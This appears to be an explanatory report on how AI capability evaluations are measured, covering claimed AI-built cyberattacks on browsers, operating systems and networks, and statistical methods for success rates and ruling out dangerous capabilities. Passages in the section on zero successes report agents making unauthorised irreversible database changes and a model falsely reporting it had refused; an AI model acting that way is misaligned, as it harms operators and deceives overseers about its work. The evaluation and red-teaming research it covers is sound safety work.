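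The other evidence came from longer tests against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or influence its direction. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released product's security features. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

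| Words in the first condition | What the published evidence contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks using previously unknown flaws | Strong |
| "of all severity levels" | Severe examples, but no breakdown by severity | Partial |
| "many" | Full results for one browser and one operating system | Weak |
| "hardened real-world" | The official browser release and a hardened operating system | Strong for these two |
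| "critical systems" | Widely deployed software, but no attack on a power grid or bank, for example | Depends on the definition |
| "without human intervention" | Supervision without expert ideas | Strong, with one qualification |

The browser result needs a qualification, because people discovered that the first success was against an easier target and told Astra to try again. This was not technical guidance, but it was a check that Astra had apparently not made itself. This kind of check matters because the 29-hour success alone would not have supported the word "hardened".

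The weakest part of the claim is the word "many". Two successes show that Astra can break into some hardened systems, but checking those two more closely can't show that it can break into many. Irregular's tests broaden the evidence in one way. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one of the browser successes, the testers had switched off an important layer of protection.

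This failure in a separate test does not undo OpenAI's two verified successes. The targets may have been different, the budgets may have been smaller, and the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". But the failure is evidence against assuming that the browser and the operating system were typical of hardened systems.

OpenAI's public summary also changed the wording, describing Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access. It omits "critical" and "of all severity levels", the two phrases for which the published evidence is incomplete, but keeps "many".

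Unpublished evidence could fill the gap. OpenAI is withholding product names, configurations and technical details because some systems may remain unpatched. It also says the hardened targets "included" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others. A list of every target tried, with the number of attempts and the outcome for each, would help a great deal, because two successes out of two targets would suggest a much higher success rate than two out of twenty. OpenAI could publish those totals without naming any product, or have an outside auditor confirm them.

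The second way of meeting the threshold has better support now than it had in September. Irregular's attack scenarios had already shown that GPT-6 Astra could carry out long operations, but not all of them tested it against hardened targets. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI gave Astra only an objective, and it developed new techniques and took over a simulated network with much stronger defences. A network with no security team may not count as a hardened target, but this takeover is much closer to the wording of the threshold than two attacks on single products.

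OpenAI had good reason to apply stronger safeguards without waiting for proof, since deciding late could do far more harm than deciding early. But that reasoning only supports treating Astra as if it had met the threshold, which the company began doing in August. In September, the company went further and announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The evidence published then makes this claim plausible, but establishes it for only a few systems.

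### A finding with its evidence withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a possibility claim with almost no public evidence. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

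Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed part of this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not discuss who had made the discovery. His confirmation supports the claim that a weakness exists, but the claim that AI models helped to find it depends on statements from the companies and US agencies.

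The public record leaves most of the usual questions about a demonstration unanswered. Nobody outside the companies can tell which model versions were involved, how many attempts they made, or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the second discovery reproduces the first. Otherwise, each finding needs its own check. Still, a government agency with no stake in either company has called the discovery valid. Both companies also now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and they would be unlikely to take such an expensive step if they doubted the finding.

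Withholding the details is reasonable here. By contrast, Anthropic published its July results on HAWK and the reduced version of AES because they affected no system in actual use. If an attack is practical, outsiders could create a test key and ask the company to break it, which would prove the result without revealing the method. This test would not work for a weakness that is still too slow to exploit.

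The companies distinguished the finding from the danger, writing that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Whitehouse likewise did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts. These are claims about the probability of harm, which depends on who could carry out an attack and how soon. They do not follow from the discovery being valid, and the evidence for them is also secret.

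Official wording in the United States was less consistent. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", whereas a joint statement from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The two statements are compatible if "significant" describes how much damage an attack could do, and "immediate and widespread" when it might come and how many people it would affect. The NSA was also urging operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the new standards faster. Those operators face more capable attackers than the general public, and replacing cryptography takes a long time, so they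 may need to act at once on a weakness that nobody can yet use against ordinary people.

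## Success rates and repeated attempts

One success shows that a model can do a task under test conditions, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would succeed. An attacker who can run the model many times may not need a high success rate. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and summarise the results with several measures, which can differ widely for the same model on the same task.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

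An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent and p stays the same, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

When p is 0.3, pass@10 is 97% and pass^10 is about six in a million. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that pass@k measures whether retries can rescue a task, and pass^k whether success can be reproduced consistently. For an intruder who has ten tries and needs to get in once, the relevant measure is pass@10. Pass^k matters to anyone who needs every attempt to work, including the makers of safeguards. A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests has only a 37% chance of blocking all of 100 independent ones.

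Evaluators do not know p. They observe c successes in n attempts, and the obvious method is to put c/n into the formulas in place of p. For k above 1, this gives a pass@k that is too low on average and a pass^k that is too high. The usual estimators avoid the bias by counting combinations. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n recorded attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The share that contains at least one success is the estimate:

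estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For c successes in n attempts, the matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in ten attempts and k = 5, there are 252 sets, of which 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 83%.

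An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but any one estimate can be far off. If k is 8 in the same example, every choice of eight attempts includes a success, because only seven attempts failed. The estimate is therefore 100%, but if the true p were 7%, pass@8 would be only about 44%. The method also works only if k is no larger than n, so ten attempts are too few to estimate pass@100. If no attempt succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k, even though p may not be zero.

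### What ten attempts can show

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. These counts leave the underlying success rates uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. Both intervals use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. For 3 of 10, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

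The uncertainty carries over to any measure calculated from p. If the first checkpoint's rate was between 7% and 65%, its pass@5 was between about 30% and 99%. Reporting only the estimate of 92% would make the result look far more precise than ten attempts allow.

Fisher's exact test directly assesses whether the two rates differ, which overlapping intervals do not settle. Given a total of nine successes in 20 attempts, if the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (a p-value of about 0.37). The results are therefore compatible with no change.

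These results are also compatible with a large improvement. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. It did have other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint also completed the "Cooling Tower" range, which the earlier one had not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same count as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, but this does not show that it was as capable as that checkpoint.

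Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that it performs badly with few attempts or extreme rates, and has zero width at 0% or 100%. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's hardened range, it would put the success rate at 100% with no uncertainty, while the exact interval is 74% to 100%. They prefer the Wilson interval, which gives about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts. It is narrower than the exact interval because its coverage is designed to be 95% on average, whereas the exact interval guarantees at least 95%. Either the Wilson or the exact interval is adequate for a model report that names the method it used.

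### What an average conceals

Most tests contain many tasks, and developers usually publish the average success rate. Two models with the same average can be dangerous in different ways. For example, model A might solve each of ten tasks in 10% of its attempts, while model B always solves one of them and never solves the other nine.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 10% | 10% |
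| Average pass@10 | 65% | 10% |
| Average pass^10 | Almost 0% | 10% |
| At least one success from a single attempt at each task | 65% | 100% |

If the tasks stand for ten computer systems, an attacker who wants to get into one particular system, picked at random, is better off with model A, which has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten tries. An attacker who would accept any of the ten is better off with model B, which is certain to get into one of them if it tries each system once. The 10% average doesn't show which model is more useful to an attacker, and pass@10 shows this only if the reader also knows whether the attacker needs a particular target.

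Real results show much of this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs faults in real software. One of their systems, based on the open model DeepSWE-preview, had an average pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the system solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

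Putting a test's average rate into the formula would have overstated this system's pass@5 by 35 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging the results. This requires several attempts at every task, and a reader with only the published average cannot do it.

Variation between tasks also makes the average itself less certain as a guide to other tasks. Suppose a test has M tasks with n attempts at each, and that the tasks are a random sample of some wider class. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

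variance = (V + W/n) / M

where V is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. In their worked example, a simulated model makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds in 48% of them. An analyst who treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gets a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, about 2.9 times as large.

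The larger error applies when the conclusion is about tasks outside the test. A developer who wants to know only how the model does on those 20 tasks can make the error as small as it likes by running more attempts. But a claim such as "the model can break into poorly defended company networks" covers a whole class of networks. A thousand more attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for that network but almost no information about any other.

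The tasks in a test may also resemble one another. D'Oro and colleagues study agents that operate software through the screen, and note that tasks within one application share menus and patterns of use, so success on one makes success on the others more likely. They address this by resampling the data level by level when calculating an interval, so that related tasks do not count as independent evidence. The same problem would arise in a hacking test with 30 tasks built around three types of flaw.

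### Variation from one run to the next

A model's score changes when evaluators repeat a test on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times over all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes the model always pick the most likely token, did not remove the variation, because details of the hardware and of how the software batches requests still caused small differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

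One configuration's scores ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. If a safety policy had set a cut-off at 20%, a developer that ran the test once could have scored above or below it by chance. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer than 500 tasks, so their scores probably vary more than this. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference.

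### The cost of a success

A low success rate may be no obstacle if attempts are cheap. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its average cost is the cost of one attempt divided by p.

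Irregular gives two results for a leading model on its own hacking challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model had a higher success rate on the network challenge, but a success there cost more than four times as much as one on the other challenge. Many criminals could afford either amount, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs this little.

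The expected cost is an average, so some attackers will spend much more. At a success rate of 1.7%, $224 buys about 59 attempts, which give only a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 175 attempts, which cost roughly $670. The difference matters little when the sums are this small, but it would matter if each attempt cost thousands of dollars.

The estimated cost per success is also uncertain because the success rate is uncertain. Irregular does not give the number of attempts behind its figures, but one success in 24 attempts would produce its rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 an attempt, the cost per success could then be between about $190 and $38,000. An expected cost based on one or two successes should include a range like this.

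Failed attempts account for most of the spending. A successful run stops when the model reaches its goal, but a failing run may continue until it hits the limit. This is why runs on the network challenge cost $40.18 on average but only $7.15 when the model succeeded. An attacker could save money by giving up sooner. If every success in that test came before $10 of spending, stopping all runs at that point would reduce the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

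Evaluators can look for the budget with the lowest cost per success. In their joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular both calculated this cost for difficult challenges at a series of budgets. It was high when the budget was too small for the model to finish, fell as successes appeared, and rose again once the extra spending went mainly on runs that had already gone wrong. Reporting only the cost at an overly large budget will make the attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

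Irregular acknowledges that a skilled group with better tools may pay less than the evaluators did, and that a novice who cannot reproduce the test software may pay more. Prices also fall over time, so the company suggests publishing token counts as well, which let readers recalculate the cost later. The measure covers only the model and its tools. If someone has to check each result by hand, that cost belongs in the calculation too and may well exceed the cost of the run.

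### When failure has a price

Both pass@k and expected cost per success assume that the attacker can keep trying. According to Irregular, this is realistic for hacking when the attacker has many possible targets, a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, and defenders struggle to pick out real threats among harmless traffic and other failed attacks. Attackers are also hard to identify, so they are rarely punished for failed attempts. A criminal group that attacks many targets in this way cares mostly about cost.

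A state agency trying to enter one particular system without being noticed needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, so a low cost per attempt is little help. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then repair the flaw it relied on, and exposure may cause a diplomatic crisis.

A small extension of the formula shows how quickly detection changes the picture. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack. Each attempt then succeeds, fails unnoticed so that the attacker can try again, or fails and closes the route. With no limit on money, the chance of succeeding before the route closes is

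P(success before detection) = p / (p + d(1 − p))

The success rate in Irregular's cryptography challenge was 1.7%. At that rate, an attacker whose failures never alert anyone will eventually succeed. If 1% of failures alert someone, the chance of success is 63%, and if 10% do, it is 15%. If every failure closes the route, the attacker has one attempt and a 1.7% chance. The formula does not account for defenders noticing a successful attempt in time to limit the damage, so the true figures for a well-defended target would be lower.

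This is one reason to be careful with results from "The Last Ones", where setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts means near-certain success for someone who can keep trying against an unmonitored network. That result is much less informative about a network whose defenders respond to the first failure, even if the model behaves the same way. To use the formula, evaluators would have to measure d as well as p, which requires ranges with realistic monitoring.

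### Longer attempts and larger budgets

The success rate p depends on how much computing the model may use in each attempt. Evaluators usually cap this by limiting tokens or turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the result it sees. AISI and Irregular tested models from November 2025 and earlier with unusually high limits, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

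In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain therefore costs more than the last, but even at the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Anyone comparing two published time horizons therefore needs to check that the budgets match.

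The effect can be just as large on a single task. With the limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest tasks. AISI found that it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. A developer who had tested only with the limit might have concluded that the model could not do the sixth task.

An evaluator with a fixed total budget has to choose between one long attempt and several shorter ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two on five tests outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget into ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average score rose only from 63% to 65%.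 Three of the newer models did worse there with ten short attempts than with one long one. Across all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget.

AISI reports that no model completed the range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as much computing as one of 100 million, but on this evidence all ten would have failed. A low pass@10 from short attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail in one long attempt.

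Reports also need to define what counts as an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one run, so a "single attempt" may contain dozens of guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the further submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9 when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback realistic when answers can also be checked outside the test, as when a model can run a program to see whether it works, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

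More spending does not help with every kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what completed runs would have scored under lower spending limits, which avoids confusing the effect of the budget with ordinary variation between runs. Success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, but did not improve meaningfully on BOTS v1, a defensive test. One test of each kind is weak evidence that spending generally helps attackers more than defenders.

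### Is the best of several attempts a fair measure?

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change a model's score, as Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench shows. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that take a person several hours. A score of 0 stands for a poor starting solution and 1 for a good human-written one. DeepMind first reported an average of about 0.15. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 for the same version of the model and explains that the company had recalculated the results using the method of the evaluation group METR.

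The later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes this method. DeepMind assumed that a researcher had 32 hours of model time for each task, enough for either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It drew many random samples of that size from its recorded runs, took the best score in each sample and summarised those scores. The best runs scored between 50% and 125% of what the human-written solutions scored. DeepMind still judged the model to be below its alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because it expected these tasks to be unusually easy for AI.

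A user gets roughly 0.15 from a typical run and roughly 0.73 from running the model many times and keeping the best result. Both numbers are correct, but the model card shows how easy they are to confuse, since its text still puts the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average, a few pages after the table that gives 0.73.

Critics object that measures such as pass@k overstate what a model can do in practice. One argument is that as k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any per-attempt success rate p above zero, so even a program that writes random text would eventually pass. This is a good reason to always report pass@k with the cost of k attempts, because a success is a practical danger if it takes $200 of attempts, but not if it takes more computing than exists in the world.

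D'Oro and colleagues make a different objection, arguing that the relevant figure for agents that operate a computer is the success rate of a single attempt. Researchers designed pass@k for programming problems, where a tester can run each of a model's candidate programs separately and keep whichever works. An agent that operates a computer changes things as it goes, so if it deletes the wrong files on the first attempt, a perfect second attempt does not undo the damage.

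To support this, they recorded one successful sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each task in a test and wrote a short script that replayed it regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a well-known test that always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the advanced model that had produced the recordings scored 70.6%. They also prove that, when a test is fully predictable, such a script's expected score equals the original model's pass@k. On their own test, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting point, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. They conclude that pass@k on a fixed test measures the ability to find and reuse a successful sequence rather than reliable skill.

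The objection is sound for an ordinary user, but many attackers want to find one successful sequence and reuse it. An attacker can use a working exploit for a widely installed program against every copy that shares the flaw, without running the model again. If failed attempts damage the practice copy, the attacker can restore it. In the experiment, however, the script failed once the targets differed from the recording, so an attack that has to adapt to each network may need a fresh success every time.

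Another argument for counting occasional successes is that a low success rate may be easy to raise. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a success rate of 10% "can likely be easily improved". Milletarì and Kundu provide some evidence for this. They compared an open model with a version trained further on business tasks. The training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five settings but hardly changed pass@20, so it seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. However, these models started at around 50%, so the result does not show that a rate of 10% would be easy to raise.

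The reply to the critics depends above all on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer usually knows when it has worked, so ten attempts at a 10% success rate give a 65% chance of getting in. If someone asks a model ten times how to overcome a laboratory problem, at the same success rate, there is also a 65% chance that at least one answer is right. But a person who cannot tell which answers are right, and picks one at random, still has only a 10% chance of picking a right one. Testing each answer in the laboratory would take time, materials and skill.

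DeepMind's method reflects this distinction. In one RE-Bench task, the model cannot see its own score, so nobody relying on the model alone could pick out the best run. For that task, *Gemini 2.5* uses the average of the runs instead of the best.

Many cases fall between these extremes because checks can be imperfect. Suppose a model finds a real software flaw in 1% of its attempts, and an automatic check passes every real flaw but also 5% of the failed attempts. Only about one in six of the findings that pass will be real. An attacker who can test them all on a private copy of the software loses little from the false ones, but an attacker who has to try each one on a live, monitored system will mostly set off alarms.

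## What no successes in a test can show

When a model fails every attempt, its true success rate may still be well above zero. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 50 on average has an 82% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A run of failures does support an upper bound, the highest success rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

### The upper bound after zero successes

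As in the formula for pass@k, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 26%. For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from taking logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

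| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many. The bound is one-sided because no lower limit is needed when there are no successes. The two-sided method used earlier for 3 successes in 10 attempts would give 31% after ten failures, so a report should name the version it uses. The 95% means that a model with a success rate above the bound would fail every attempt less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the model before the test.

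An upper bound on the success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. Ten failures in a test can't exclude a success rate of 25%, at which an attacker with ten attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester needs more than 28 times as many attempts as the attacker can make, all of them failures (ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.9 is about 28.4).

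Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows that a short test can easily miss a real problem. He gave AI agents tasks in a simulated company database and recorded when they made unauthorised, irreversible changes. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made such changes in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show none 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

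The formula also assumes that the scoring catches every success. In 12 of 16 runs on the same task, a Llama model made the forbidden change and then wrote that it had refused. Khurdi found these changes by comparing the database before and after each run, but anyone grading only the transcripts would have recorded those runs as safe. If the scoring catches only half of the successes, ten recorded failures give an upper bound on p of 52% instead of 26%.

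### "Did not", "cannot", "ruled out" and "cannot rule out"

"The model did not complete the task" describes what happened in a test, and it is as true after one failed attempt as after a thousand. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and reported "no confirmed instances". This wording also makes no claim about what the models would do elsewhere, and "confirmed" leaves room for doubtful cases. Two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work, and a refusal is weak evidence about how a model would behave if it accepted.

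The claim that a model cannot do something is much stronger, and no number of failures can prove it, because the upper bound on its success rate never reaches zero. It needs other support, such as knowledge of how the system works. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Such arguments are rarely available for a general-purpose model that can write code and use tools.

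Ruling out a capability means concluding from test results that the model lacks it. This is a weaker claim than "cannot" if it states a rate, a confidence level and the test conditions, as in "we ruled out a success rate above 1%, at 95% confidence, with these tools and this budget". Without a rate, readers cannot tell whether the developer has ruled out a success rate of one in three or one in a thousand.

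"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and it can be true either because the model came close to succeeding or because the test was too small to settle the matter. After ten failures, a tester cannot rule out a 20% success rate, even if the model has almost no chance of succeeding. When OpenAI used the phrase about GPT-6 Astra in August, it was a warning, because preliminary results suggested the model had the capability. After a small test with no successes, the phrase might mean only that the developer should run more attempts.

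Treating "did not" as "cannot" is a common mistake outside AI too. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reports a study in the journal PNAS that found that researchers writing academic papers typically interpret a non-significant result as "no effect". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence testing instead, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the data show that the effect is smaller.

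### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, apply similar reasoning to capability tests. Their starting assumption is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, p0. The tester may conclude that it is lower only if the observed number of successes, k, or fewer, would be unlikely at p0:

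P(k or fewer successes in n attempts, if p = p0) ≤ 0.05

With k = 0, this is the same calculation as the upper bound, but it also covers tests with a few successes. For a threshold of 1%, the tester needs 299 attempts if none succeeds, 473 if one does and 628 if two do.

A test for absence also needs power, meaning a good chance of establishing absence when the capability is absent or very rare. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, a plan of 299 attempts that allows no successes has a 74% chance of clearing the model. A plan of 628 attempts that allows up to two successes has a 97% chance.

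Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The abstract does not name these evaluations, and the result depends on which thresholds the two researchers inferred from the claims. If a policy's threshold is a 1% success rate, a test of ten attempts cannot rule out that rate, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all ten attempts 90% of the time. Small sets of hard tasks have the same weakness. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest group, but if those seven are a random sample of such challenges, the result is compatible with Astra solving up to 35% of all such challenges.

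Sequential testing can reduce the cost. Instead of fixing the number of attempts, the tester checks the evidence after each one and stops when it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific rates, such as a threshold p0 of 1% and a much safer p1 of 0.1%. The tester keeps a running score:

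- Each failure adds ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)], or about 0.009.
- Each success subtracts ln(p0/p1), or about 2.3, which cancels some 254 failures.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the stopping boundaries. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, testing stops with a finding of absence when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and with the opposite finding when it falls to −2.94. A run with no successes ends after 326 attempts, according to a formula in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). A fixed plan with the same limits on error needs 628 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes a little over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the fixed plan. The tester has to choose the rule before starting, because stopping whenever the results look good would make the stated error rate meaningless.

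Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which raises the chance of at least one error. If 20 capabilities were all exactly at their thresholds, 20 independent tests with a 5% error rate would have a 64% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this problem, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and a threshold of 1%, declaring a capability absent would then require 597 attempts without a success instead of 299.

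*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. The warning is about trials that start by assuming no effect, where a correction makes danger harder to establish. A test for absence starts by assuming the capability is present, so a correction makes safety harder to establish. Avoiding strict corrections in the first case and using them in the second both put the burden of proof on the claim of safety.

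### How far a clean result should change beliefs

An upper bound does not show how much a clean result should reassure someone who already had a view about the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) studies this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. She defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget.

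The calculation compares a high harm rate, p_u, with a lower and acceptable one, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the high rate divided by its probability at the low rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 means that the result should hardly change anyone's mind. For example, the public test AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the two possible success rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of seeing no successes is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

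The ratios vary a great deal with the harm rate. In each row below, the lower rate is half the higher one, and ratios below 1 favour the lower rate.

| Higher rate | Ratio after 0 harmful outputs in 520 | Ratio after 1 in 520 | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

So 520 prompts can give strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. The evidence a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers wrongly releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 9,204 clean prompts when the higher rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

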